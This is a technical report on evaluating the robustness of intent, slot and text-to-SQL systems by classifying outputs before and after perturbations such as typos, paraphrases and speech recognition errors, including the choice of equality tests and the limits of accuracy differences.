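# Measuring the robustness of language understanding systems from their outputs before and after input perturbation

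## Language understanding systems and how perturbed inputs test them

A language understanding system turns a typed or spoken utterance into something other software can act on, such as a command, a database query, a label or an answer. Voice assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant use these systems. Their users misspell words, phrase the same request in many ways and speak over background noise, so a system that does well on clean test sentences may do much worse in everyday use. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its input varies in these ways.

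One way to measure robustness is to run each test sentence through the system twice, first in its original form and then deliberately altered, and compare the two outputs with each other and with the right answer. Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023) developed this comparison for speech recognition errors in *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness*. They made no assumptions about the output format or the system's design, so the comparison also works for other kinds of change and other tasks.

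### From an utterance to an outcome

Suppose that a user says "wake me at nine am". Assistants commonly break such a request into three parts, for which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, give the standard terms. The domain is the general subject, here alarm clocks as opposed to flights or calendars. The intent is the task that the user wants done, here setting an alarm. The slots are the details that the task needs, each with a name and a value. For this utterance the result is:

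- domain: `alarm`
- intent: `set_alarm`
- slots: `time = nine am`

The simplest systems use handwritten patterns, but most learn from sentences that people have labelled with the right domain, intent and slots. *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used collection of such sentences, with a million utterances in 51 languages, 18 domains, 60 intents and 55 kinds of slot. A system that learns from it has to pick one of the 60 intents and then find the words that fill the slots.

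Other systems return different kinds of output for similar requests. The models in *Evaluating Byte and Wordpiece Level Models for Massively Multilingual Semantic Parsing* (2022) write intent and slots as a single bracketed string, which for the running example would be `[IN:ALARM_SET [SL:TIME nine am ] ]`. A program that queries a database might turn "what time is my alarm" into `SELECT time FROM alarms`. A plain classifier returns only the label `set_alarm`, and another component extracts the time. A chatbot may reply in free text, such as "Okay, I'll wake you at 9:00".

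In this report, "outcome" means any of these, or whatever else the system returns for one input. The expected outcome is the one the test set records as correct for the original input.

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to the input that a tester makes in order to see what happens to the outcome. The main kinds look like this when applied to the running utterance:

| Perturbation | Changed utterance |
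|---|---|
| Typo | wake me at nien am |
| Casing | WAKE me at nine am |
| Paraphrase | set an alarm for nine in the morning |
| Added distraction | it's my sister's birthday so wake me at nine am |
| Speech recognition error | make me at nine am |

In every row the user still wants an alarm at nine, so the expected outcome stays as it was.

Software can make many of these changes automatically. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, wrote programs for fourteen kinds, seven that alter characters and seven that alter words. Their typos imitate real ones. The replacement method swaps a letter for its neighbour on the keyboard, the deletion method leaves the first and last letters of a word in place, and another method uses Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. Even small changes like these can change a model's output. One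 of their models correctly labelled a question about the length of Alaska's coastline as a question about a distance, but labelled it as a question about a state when "length" and "coastline" were misspelled.

Researchers group input perturbations in different ways. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, chose seven kinds of noise found in real conversations between people and bots: abbreviations, casing, misspellings, morphological variants (other grammatical forms of a word), paraphrases, punctuation and synonyms. They found that common kinds substantially lowered the performance of the models they tested, on both intents and slots. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, used three broader groups: language variety, speech characteristics and noise. Testers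 can compare outcomes in the same way whichever list they use, but the list determines which kinds of robustness they measure, since a system may handle capital letters well and fail on paraphrases.

Paraphrases need more care than typos because rewording easily adds content. For a competition, FitzGerald and colleagues had professional annotators paraphrase a sample of English utterances, and the paraphrases contained 49% more slots per utterance than the originals. If someone rewrites the alarm request as "get me up at nine on Friday", the old expected outcome is no longer correct because it lacks a date.

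In an adversarial attack, the tester searches for the input change that harms the model's performance most, often using the model's internal weights. Moradi and Samwald regard the resulting inputs as worst cases, unlike the noise a system ordinarily encounters. Their own perturbation programs need no access to the model.

### Speech recognition in front of language understanding

When the user speaks instead of typing, two programs usually work in sequence. A speech recogniser converts the audio to text, and the language understanding system receives only that text. *Center for Artificial Intelligence Challenge on Conversational AI Correctness*, by Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues, describes a 2023 competition and includes an example in which the user asks to set the reception room thermostat to 82 degrees Fahrenheit. The recogniser transcribes the request, and the language understanding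 system returns the domain `Airconditioner`, the intent `SetTemperatureToValueOnDevice` and two slots, one for the device and one for the temperature.

The language understanding system has no access to the audio, so the recogniser's errors stay in the text. Some matter more than others. In their robustness experiments, Kubis and colleagues often found "10" where the original text had "ten", which a human reader would easily understand, and "at" where it had "add", which removes the verb from a command such as "add milk to my list". A worse error would be "five" for "nine", which leaves a valid request for the wrong hour. The system cannot recover the right hour from that sentence alone.

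Even then, the expected outcome is still an alarm at nine, because the test set records what the user wanted, not what the recogniser wrote. A poor result with speech errors can therefore reflect the recogniser as much as the language understanding system. This is the right thing to measure for a company that ships the two together, but someone choosing between two language understanding systems has reason to run both on the same transcripts.

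Developers have had some reason to neglect speech recognition errors, since written test sentences are much easier to get than recordings. *RADDLE* (2020), a benchmark for dialogue systems, notes that almost all such systems had assumed written input, and cites evidence that training on written text leaves them very sensitive to recognition errors. Kubis and colleagues addressed the shortage of recordings with a method called back transcription. They converted written test sentences into synthetic speech and transcribed it with a speech recogniser, which introduced realistic errors into the text.

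### Accuracy, F-score and robustness

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the outcome equals the expected outcome. If a system returns the right intent for 880 of 1,000 utterances, its intent accuracy is 0.88.

Slots call for something finer, because a command can be partly right. Precision is the share of the slots returned that are correct. Recall is the share of the expected slots that the system returned correctly. The F-score, in its usual form F1, combines the two:

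F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "Make an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104", which has three slots: a person, a time and a room. A system that returns the person and the room but omits the time has a precision of 1, since everything it returned is correct, a recall of 2/3, and an F1 of 0.8. If it instead returns all three slots but gives the time as 11:30, precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3.

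A stricter alternative is exact match accuracy, which counts an utterance as right only if the domain, intent and every slot are right. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the 2023 competition, the winning system had an intent accuracy of 0.916 and an exact match accuracy of 0.754. The organisers' baseline had a higher intent accuracy, 0.945, but a lower exact match accuracy, 0.682, because it made more mistakes with slots. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of the output counts as the outcome before they can discuss whether a system's outcomes are stable.

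None of these figures measures robustness when it is computed on clean text alone. Moradi and Samwald define robustness as consistently good performance, both when a change to the input should leave the output the same and when it should change the output. A system that returns `set_alarm` for every input is stable, but it gets every request for the weather wrong. A useful system must be both stable and accurate, and a single number for either can hide a lack of the other.

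The opposite case, a system that is accurate on average but easily upset, is easy to find. Moradi and Samwald tested several language models on sorting questions into types, scoring them with a form of F1 that equals accuracy when each input gets exactly one label. On clean text, RoBERTa, a model from 2019, scored 93.1, and ELMo, an older model that builds word representations from characters, scored 84.8. They then made at most one character alteration in each test question. Averaged over seven alteration methods, RoBERTa lost 17.1 points and ELMo lost 8.8, which left both at 76.0.

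That tie deserves limited weight. On a question answering task, RoBERTa also lost more than ELMo but kept a lead of nearly four points, and both models are now old. Still, the example shows that a ranking on clean text may not hold once the text contains a few typos. An average loss of 17 points does not identify which answers changed, or whether some wrong answers became right while more right ones became wrong. To find that out, a tester has to compare the outcomes before and after perturbation for each pair of inputs.

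### Judging from outcomes alone

For each test sentence, the method requires the expected outcome and the system's outcomes before and after the perturbation. The tester checks whether each of the system's outcomes matches the expected one and, if both are wrong, whether they match each other. These checks sort every sentence into one of five cases, and the scores are counts of sentences across these cases.

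This requires only a test of whether two outcomes are the same. The method is "representation-independent" because it works with any output format that allows this test. "Representation" here refers to the output format, not to a neural network's internal representations (the patterns of numbers it computes between input and output), which the method does not use.

Comparing outputs lets a tester use the same test on very different systems. Jurafsky and Martin give a handwritten pattern for the alarm intent that matches phrases such as "wake me", "set an alarm" and "get me up". The pattern has no weights or probabilities to inspect, but a tester can still see whether it matches a sentence. It matches "wake me at nien am", because the typo falls outside the phrase, but not "wkae me at nine am". The tester can give the same two sentences to a trained classifier and to a large text-generating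 model behind a vendor's interface, and count changes in the same way for all three. With the largest models there may be little alternative. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, call models with billions of parameters inherently opaque, and an outside tester often has no access to the parameters.

The output format still affects how hard it is to test whether two outputs are the same. Comparing labels is trivial. For slots, someone has to decide whether "nine am" and "09:00" are the same value. Jurafsky and Martin describe dictionaries that do this for place names, so that "SF" and "San Francisco" count as one city. Two database queries can differ in every line and fetch the same rows. Two free-text replies will rarely agree word for word, so a strict comparison would report a change nearly every time, while a loose one might treat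 "I'll wake you at 9:00" as equal to "I'll wake you at 9:00 pm".

When an utterance has more than one intent, such as "wake me at nine am and turn off the heating", a tester must also decide whether getting only one intent right counts as correct. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, finds that multilingual datasets for such requests remain scarce compared with those for single intents. Two testers who make different but sensible choices on these questions will get different scores for the same system.

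Outcomes also don't show how close a system came to changing its answer. A classifier's probability for `set_alarm` might fall from 0.98 to 0.52 after a typo, but the label would stay the same, so this near miss would count as perfect stability. When the label does change, the outcomes don't show why. In the Alaska question, the misspelling of "length" may well have destroyed the cue for a distance and left "state" as the strongest word in the sentence, but the two labels fit other explanations equally well. A tester could misspell one word at a time to narrow down the cause. Kubis and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale by going back to the texts and fitting a statistical model that relates particular recognition errors to harmful changes in the outcome. This can help a developer find the words that cause trouble, but learning how the system processes those words requires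 examining its internals.

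## Classifying each pair of outputs before and after a perturbation

Kubis and colleagues record five items for each test sentence, or sample, s: its two versions and the three outcomes. For the alarm request with one misheard word, the record might look like this:

| Item | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r(s) | the original text | wake me at nine am |
| h(s) | the perturbed text | make me at nine am |
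| e(s) | the expected outcome, taken from the test set | `set_alarm` |
| b(s) | the outcome before the perturbation, for r(s) | `set_alarm` |
| a(s) | the outcome after the perturbation, for h(s) | `create_event` |

The letter h stands for "hypothesis", the usual term in speech recognition for a transcript that may contain errors. For other perturbations, h(s) is the paraphrase or the sentence with the typo.

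The classification uses only e, b and a, not the two texts. A tester needs the texts to check whether the perturbation changed anything, since a good recogniser often returns the original sentence, and later to trace a harmful change back to particular words.

### Three comparisons, five cases

Three outcomes form three pairs, which gives the tester three questions:

1. Is b = e? In other words, was the system right before the perturbation?
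2. Is a = e? Was it right afterwards?
3. If both answers are no, is b = a? Did it make the same mistake twice?

The answers to these questions place each sample in exactly one of five cases. Three yes-or-no comparisons have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of answers, but equality is transitive, so if any two of the comparisons hold, the third must too. For example, if b = e and a = e, then b = a. This rules out the three combinations with exactly two yeses and leaves five: yes to all three, yes to just one (in three ways), and no to all three.

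Here they are for the running utterance, with the intent alone as the outcome and `set_alarm` as the expected one:

| b = e | a = e | b = a | Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | stable correct (CC) | `set_alarm` | `set_alarm` |
| yes | no | no | correct-to-incorrect change (CI) | `set_alarm` | `create_event` |
| no | yes | no | incorrect-to-correct change (IC) | `create_event` | `set_alarm` |
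| no | no | no | changed error (ID) | `set_timer` | `create_event` |
| no | no | yes | unchanged error (IS) | `set_timer` | `set_timer` |

An incorrect-to-correct change happens when a wrong word or spelling accidentally pushes the system towards the right answer, even though damaged text should be harder to understand.

Kubis and colleagues define only the three cases in which the outcome changes. Their counts use one column for both stable cases, although a user would care a good deal whether the output was correct both times or wrong in the same way both times. For intents with one of their two speech synthesisers, that column contains 2,746 of the 2,974 test utterances. The classifier's accuracy on the original text was 0.88, which implies that it gave the same wrong intent both times for roughly 300 of the 2,746.

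Comparing b only with a has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether the outputs are correct. Vasu and Mangannavar (2026), in *GLARE*, built a system that turns questions about an image classifier into database queries, and measured how often a paraphrased question led to the same result as the original. Their trained model was consistent in 94.1% of tests and a set of handwritten patterns in 95.0%. But on unperturbed questions, the model returned the right result 95.2% of the time and the patterns only 74.4%. A fair share of the patterns' consistent results were therefore probably wrong both before and after paraphrasing.

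### What counts as the same outcome

The proof assumes that the tester can tell whether two outcomes are equal. For anything richer than a label, the tester has to choose an equality test, and each has its own way of going wrong:

| Equality test | Wrongly treats as the same | Wrongly treats as different |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the whole command | nothing, if the command records all that matters | `nine am` and `09:00` |
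| Match per slot | commands that agree on this slot and differ elsewhere | `nine am` and `09:00` |
| Match of query results | different queries that happen to return the same rows | results that differ by a harmless extra column |
| String containment | "9:00" and "19:00" | "nine am" and "09:00" |
| Numeric tolerance | values whose small difference matters | equal amounts in different units |
| Two-way entailment | answers whose difference the classifier misses | a short and a long answer with the same content |
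| A language model as judge | varies with the model and the prompt | varies with the model and the prompt |

A test that wrongly treats equivalent outcomes as different makes the system look less robust than it is, because it counts changes that did not happen. For example, the system may return `nine am` for the typed request and `09:00` for the transcribed one, because the recogniser writes numbers as digits. Exact match then counts a stable correct case as a correct-to-incorrect change. A test that wrongly treats different outcomes as the same misses real changes, so the system looks more robust than it is.

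The easiest way to fix wrong separation is to convert every value to a standard form before comparing. For example, `nine am` and `09:00` both become `09:00`, so exact match works. The proof still holds if each outcome has exactly one standard form, because equality between standard forms is transitive. Looser tests don't guarantee transitivity.

String containment checks whether the expected answer occurs somewhere in the output. It accepts "Okay, I'll wake you at nine am" when the expected answer is "nine am", but it also accepts "I can't set an alarm for nine am". The expected answer is the obvious string to search for in b and in a, but neither output is the reference when the tester compares b with a, so the result can depend on which one the tester searches for in the other. If b is "nine am" and a is "Okay, I'll wake you at nine am", searching for b in a finds a match, but searching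 for a in b does not.

Numeric tolerance suits measurements and percentages. Vasu and Mangannavar accept numbers within 1% of the expected value, ignore row order and permit extra columns. If a result still doesn't match, they compare the values in its first column with the expected ones and call it a partial match if more than half of the distinct values across the two lists appear in both. These allowances are sensible for judging correctness but less suitable for deciding whether an outcome changed, since a count that moves from 1,000 to 1,008 has changed.

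### Whole commands and single slots

A tester can compare structured commands whole or slot by slot. Take a longer request, "wake me at nine am on Friday with the radio", and suppose that the recogniser writes "five" for "nine":

| Slot | Expected | Before | After | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `time` | nine am | nine am | five am | CI |
| `date` | Friday | Friday | Friday | CC |
| `sound` | radio | radio | radio | CC |
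| Whole command | | right | wrong | CI |

Per-slot counting gives two stable slots and one harmful change. Whole-command matching gives only one harmful change, the same result as if all three slots had gone wrong.

Scoring whole commands becomes stricter as the number of slots grows. If each slot has a 0.9 probability of staying right after a perturbation, independently of the others, the probability that all of them stay right is about 0.73 for three slots (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 0.59 for five. The winning system in the 2023 competition that Kubis and colleagues organised shows a similar effect. It scored 0.916 for intents, 0.963 for domains and 0.872 for slots. The product of these scores is 0.77, which is lower than any of them and close to the system's whole-command score of 0.754. The closeness is only suggestive, because the slot score counts correctly recognised words instead of whole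 sets of slots.

In their paper on back transcription, Kubis and colleagues suggest that counting a whole sample as wrong because of one incorrect slot may be too restrictive, since their slot model scored far lower than their intent and domain models. They leave finer measures to future work.

Whole-command matching can also hide new errors. Suppose the system had missed the `sound` slot both before and after the perturbation. The command would then be wrong both times, but in different ways, which makes it a changed error. Whole-command accuracy would stay the same even though the `time` slot went from right to wrong. Per-slot counting would record one correct-to-incorrect change, one stable correct slot and one unchanged error.

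When counting per slot, the tester has to treat "absent" as a value, because a slot can appear in one outcome and be missing from another. If the system invents a `date` slot only after the perturbation, then e and b are both "absent", a is not, and the slot is a correct-to-incorrect change. The tester should count only slots that appear in at least one of the three outcomes, because counting every kind of slot in MASSIVE would add dozens of trivially stable cases per sentence. Long requests carry more weight than short ones under per-slot counting because they contribute more slots.

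Whole-command matching is closer to what the user experiences, because an alarm set for the wrong time is a failed request even if the day and the radio are right. A developer who wants to know what broke will learn more from matching individual slots. Computing both counts requires no extra runs of the system, so there is little reason not to report both.

### Comparing database queries by their results

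*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) defines two queries as equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this for all queries, so practical tests approximate it. Matching the text can reject equivalent queries that are written differently, while comparing results on a single database can accept queries that would return different results on another.

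Comparing query results rather than the queries themselves can miss changes caused by a perturbation. Suppose a system maps the question "what time is my alarm on Friday" to `SELECT time FROM alarms WHERE day = 'Friday'`, but after a perturbation it drops the condition and returns `SELECT time FROM alarms`. If the test database contains only one alarm, on Friday at nine, both queries return 09:00 and the pair counts as stable correct. A database with a second alarm, on another day and at a different time, would expose the change.

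Zhong and colleagues therefore built sets of databases that make such coincidences unlikely. For each reference query, they automatically generated an average of 94 close variants, for instance by replacing "at least 34" with "more than 34" or by dropping a condition. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout and kept a database only if the reference and some variant returned different results on it but the same results on every database already kept. About 42 databases per query were enough to distinguish more than 99% of the variants from the reference.

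They applied these sets to 21 systems submitted to Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into queries. Checking results on the original database alone wrongly accepted 6.5% of predictions on average, and 11.0% on the hardest questions. The benchmark's official method, which compares queries clause by clause, wrongly rejected 2.6% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. Zhong and colleagues also manually examined 100 predictions that passed on their databases but failed the official method, and found all 100 equivalent to the reference.

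*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) went further and used a program that searches for a small database on which two queries return different results. The search was run on every query that the official test had accepted from ten systems on 1,533 questions from BIRD, another benchmark. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the top-ranked system dropped to third.

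System errors caused only part of this fall. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected by hand 50 disagreements between one system's queries and the reference queries. The system's query was wrong in only 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in most of the rest. For example, all ten systems disagreed with the reference query for a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. That reference query contained a condition that the database software interprets differently from how its human author intended.

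A wrong reference e causes predictable misclassifications. If the system gives the same right answer twice, the pair counts as an unchanged error. If the system goes from the right answer to a wrong one, the pair counts as a changed error, or as an improvement if the wrong answer matches e. The comparison of b with a doesn't involve e, so it is unaffected. A tester who finds many unchanged errors should therefore check a sample of references before attributing the errors to the system. The BIRD results support this. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the official test with queries that differed from the reference, and Klopfenstein and colleagues judged the reference faulty for 31 of those questions.

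Searching for a counterexample can also be inconclusive, because the search may run out of time or meet a query that it can't handle. *SpotIt* still counts such a query as passing, which biases the test towards merging outputs. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a similar checker that runs only after two results match, considers at most two rows per table and stops after 30 seconds. It can return an inconclusive verdict. In a robustness test, an inconclusive comparison of a with e could mean either a stable correct case or a harmful change, so it is safer to report the number of such pairs than to assign them to a category without saying so.

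### Comparing free text by meaning

One widely used test for free-text answers relies on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. The paper uses this test to measure how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning, but the test can also compare b with a.

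Their program joins each answer to its question, since "Paris" on its own does not entail "The capital of France is Paris". It then gives the two texts to a language model trained to label pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, once in each order. Both orders must be labelled entailment. A robustness test has two versions of the question, and the original is the natural one to use in all three comparisons because it records what the user wanted.

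Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the two-way entailment test was right 92.7% of the time on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another. However, *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples where the test separates correct answers because they present the same facts in a different order or because one adds a detail. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a longer sentence. On a scale where 1 means equivalent, the entailment models' scores averaged 0.29. The average was 0.27 for pairs of a full sentence and the bare reference answer.

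These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that differ in length, and they were proposing a replacement, so their figures show how the test performs on hard pairs, not typical ones. But similar pairs are common in robustness testing, because test sets often contain a bare reference such as "nine am" while a chatbot replies in sentences. If the entailment test fails because of that difference in form, it marks both b and a as wrong, and a pair that is correct before and after the perturbation is classified as an unchanged error.

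Another method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close the two lists are. The 2024 paper on semantic embeddings recommends this because it tolerates small differences in wording, but it can also miss differences that matter. When Hoche and colleagues altered only the key fact in correct answers, a general-purpose model of this kind gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. This is the worse failure for a robustness test, which has to separate pairs such as "I'll wake you at nine" and "I'll wake you at five".

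A tester can also ask a large language model to judge each pair. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a prompt that contains the question and two possible answers and asks the model whether the first entails the second. The paper compares the resulting groups of answers with those of human annotators, pair by pair, and reports separate figures for questions where the annotators saw only one meaning and those where they saw several. This matters because a judge that called every pair the same would agree perfectly with the annotators on single-meaning questions. Mild perturbations leave most outcomes unchanged, so a high overall agreement rate in a robustness test could come almost entirely from the unchanged pairs. The tester should therefore check the judge on pairs that a person considers different.

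Misreading the judge model's reply can also misclassify a pair. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether one answer entails another, and counts the verdict as positive if the reply contains the word "entailment". A reply of "no entailment" would therefore also count as positive. The tester can avoid this by restricting the judge to a fixed set of replies and matching the whole reply against that set.

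### When matching is not transitive

Kuhn and colleagues point out that sameness of meaning should be an equivalence relation. This means that every answer matches itself, the order of two answers makes no difference, and two answers that match a third also match each other. The proof of the five cases depends on the last property, transitivity, which several practical tests lack.

Numeric tolerance is the simplest example. Suppose a tester counts alarm times within five minutes of each other as matching. If the expected time is 9:00 and the system returns 8:56 before the perturbation and 9:04 after it, both outputs are right, but they are eight minutes apart and don't match each other. The result is yes, yes and no, a supposedly impossible combination. Other values produce the remaining two. With 9:04 before and 9:08 after, the first output is right, the second is wrong, and the two match.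 This is a harmful change when b and a are compared with e, but no change when they are compared with each other.

Matching can also fail to be transitive for text outputs. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) argues that entailment in one direction should be enough when one answer merely adds information, and takes the higher of the two entailment scores. Under this rule, "nine am" matches both "nine am on Friday" and "nine am on Monday", but the two longer answers contradict each other. A model acting as judge can also break transitivity, because it judges each pair separately and its three verdicts may be inconsistent.

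Programs that group answers resolve such conflicts in different ways. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) links every two answers that match and treats all answers connected by a chain of links as one group. Applied to the times 8:56, 9:00 and 9:04, this method puts all three in one group and reports a stable correct case. With a long enough chain, it could group times that are hours apart.

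*Propaganda AI* instead compares each answer only with the first member of a group. Kuhn and colleagues also compare with a single member, on the grounds that equivalence is transitive. If it isn't, the result depends on the order of the answers:

| First answer in the list | Groups | Case |
|---|---|---|
| expected, 9:00 | all three together | CC |
| before, 8:56 | 8:56 with 9:00, and 9:04 alone | CI |
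| after, 9:04 | 9:04 with 9:00, and 8:56 alone | IC |

The same three outcomes can therefore be classified as a stable system, a harmful perturbation or a helpful one, depending on which the program reads first. A tester can detect the problem by making all three comparisons for every sample, even when the first two seem sufficient, and counting the samples with exactly two yeses. If there are only a few, a person can resolve them, but if there are many, the equality test needs replacing. For example, rounding every time to the nearest ten minutes would restore transitivity, but it would treat 8:54 and 8:56 as different times.

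### When several answers are right

In the example with 8:56 and 9:04, it may be reasonable to say that both times are acceptable and that the outcome still changed. The difficulty comes from using one test to judge both whether an outcome is right and whether it changed.

Many tasks have more than one right answer. Zhong and colleagues give the example "who is the oldest person?" A query could sensibly return just a name, or a list of names and ages with the oldest first. They suggest collecting several reference queries for such questions. Klopfenstein and colleagues found a medical question about how many male patients had been tested and diagnosed with a certain disease. One query counted examinations and the other counted patients, and both are defensible readings of the question.

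Some benchmarks store no reference answer. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested models on instructions that a small program can verify, such as a request for exactly two names for God, separated by six asterisks. Any two suitable names in the right format pass.

Let E be the set of all acceptable answers, so that an output is right if it belongs to E. The tester then needs a separate, stricter test for whether b and a are the same. If one is right and the other wrong, they must differ, which gives two cases. If both are right or both are wrong, they can be the same or different, which gives four more. These six cases are the original five plus a new one, in which b and a are both right but different.

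If the test set stores only one of the acceptable answers, a change between two acceptable answers is misclassified. Suppose that both readings of the medical question are acceptable and that the reference counts examinations. A system that counts examinations before the perturbation and patients afterwards shows a correct-to-incorrect change, and one that does the opposite shows an improvement. If neither of a system's two acceptable answers is the reference, the result is a changed error. Some apparent fragility can therefore come from systems switching between acceptable answers.

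Whether a correct but different outcome is a fault depends on how the output is used. Few people will mind if a chatbot words its confirmation differently, and the tester can add these cases to the stable correct ones. But if a hospital manager asks the same question twice and gets two different totals, the difference will matter even though each total can be justified. A tester who counts the sixth case separately can easily merge it into the stable correct cases later, whereas one who merges them from the start has to go back to the outputs to separate them.

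### Refusals, invalid output and clarifying questions

Instead of answering, a system may refuse, produce a command that no other software can read, time out or reply with a question. The three comparisons still need a value for each of these outcomes, and the choice of value can change which case a sample falls into.

Zhong and colleagues assign a special result to any query that never finishes, which in practice means any query that exceeds a time limit. Two such queries then count as having the same outcome. If we apply this rule to robustness, a system that fails to finish both before and after the perturbation has made an unchanged error. Another option is to treat every failure as different from every other, which makes the pair a changed error. A third is to discard any pair that contains a failure.

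Suppose a system is tested on 100 sentences before and after perturbation. It is right both times on 80, goes from wrong to right on 2, and goes from right to wrong on 8. In 5 of those 8, the second output is invalid. The system is wrong both times on the other 10, which consist of 3 changed errors, 3 unchanged errors, and 4 pairs in which both outputs are invalid.

| Treatment of invalid output | CC | CI | IC | ID | IS | Total |
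|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All invalid outputs count as one outcome | 80 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 100 |
| Each invalid output counts as a different outcome | 80 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 100 |
| Pairs with an invalid output are left out | 80 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 91 |

The first two treatments differ only in how they handle errors that were present before the perturbation. Leaving pairs out is more serious because it lowers the share of initially correct sentences that went wrong from 8 in 88 (9.1%) to 3 in 83 (3.6%). The perturbation caused the five invalid outputs that are left out, so the result omits failures that the tester set out to measure.

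For most purposes it makes sense to count all invalid outputs as a single outcome, because the rest of the software can't use any of them. The tester should also report how many there were. Vasu and Mangannavar, for example, report the share of outputs that are valid queries, the share that run, and the share that return the right result. Their figures also show that validity is weak evidence of correctness. On 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or structure, 99.3% of their model's queries ran, but only 35.0% returned the right result. Their consistency measure covers only questions whose original query ran, so it excludes cases where the query fails to run both before and after the perturbation.

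A refusal counts as correct if the system should decline the request and incorrect if it shouldn't, as with the alarm request. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I'm unable to do that" should normally have the same value, or else two refusals will be recorded as a changed output. If a system sets the alarm for the typed request but refuses the transcribed one, the change is correct-to-incorrect, the same case as setting the alarm for the wrong hour. The five cases don't rank errors by severity, so a tester who considers a refusal less harmful has to count it separately within the case.

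Clarifying questions are the hardest outputs to classify. If the user types "wake me at nine am" and the system replies "In the morning or the evening?", the question is needless and a tester can fairly mark it wrong. If the recogniser has produced "make me at nine am", "Did you want to set an alarm?" is arguably the best reply, but scored against the original command it is a correct-to-incorrect change. Accepting the question as correct would make the expected outcome depend on the perturbed text, which a single e per sample doesn't allow.

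A tester can avoid the dilemma by answering the question and classifying the command that the system eventually returns. In the example, replying "yes" should lead to an alarm at nine, which counts as a stable correct case. The reply has to follow a rule set in advance, such as giving only the detail that the system requested, because repeating the whole original request would undo the perturbation. Recording the number of extra turns is also useful, because a system that asks a question after every misheard word may be tiresome to use even if it always reaches the right command.

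## What accuracy differences, F-scores and drop rates leave out

Researchers often report the result of a robustness test as a single number, the simplest being the change in accuracy. Calculating several of the usual numbers from the counts of the five cases shows which changes each number misses.

### The accuracy difference

Let N be the number of samples. Before the perturbation, the system is right in the stable correct cases and the correct-to-incorrect changes, so its accuracy is (CC + CI)/N. Afterwards it is right in the stable correct cases and the incorrect-to-correct changes, so its accuracy is (CC + IC)/N. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

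accuracy difference = (IC − CI) / N

Each improvement cancels one harmful change. Changed errors (ID) don't appear in the formula at all, because the system is wrong both times.

The counts that Kubis and colleagues published for their 2,974 test utterances show how much this can hide. These are the figures for one of their speech synthesisers, FastSpeech, with the last two columns worked out from the counts:

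| Output | CI | IC | ID | Accuracy difference | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 133 | 16 | 14 | −3.9 points | 5.5% |
| Intent | 176 | 16 | 36 | −5.4 points | 7.7% |
| All slots together | 507 | 26 | 227 | −16.2 points | 25.6% |

For slots, about 30% of the changes were from one wrong outcome to another. The accuracy difference can't exceed the share of outcomes that changed, so a large difference means that many changed, but many can also change when the difference is small.

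### Why opposite changes can nearly balance

Speech recognition errors turned eleven times as many intents from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so few of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy score. With other perturbations, the two kinds of change are much closer in number. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and asked each question 20 times with them and 20 times without. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was the same to one decimal place. But its chance of answering a given question correctly moved up or down by an average of 4.3 percentage points, after a correction for sampling noise. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, it fell by 19.7 points.

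This balance is surprising, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found an explanation by studying compressed language models. They changed the model rather than the input, but compared answers before and after in the same way. Accuracy stayed within two points of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. A model's wrong answers tend to have a smaller lead in probability over the runner-up than its right ones, so a slight disturbance changes them more easily. In one compressed version of Llama2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

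Suppose a model with those rates starts at 60% accuracy, and one in three of the wrong answers that change becomes right. Right answers that become wrong then make up 3.0% of all answers (0.6 × 0.05), wrong answers that become right make up 1.8% (0.4 × 0.132 × 1/3), and wrong answers that change but stay wrong make up 3.5%. In total, 8.3% of the answers change, but accuracy falls by only 1.2 points.

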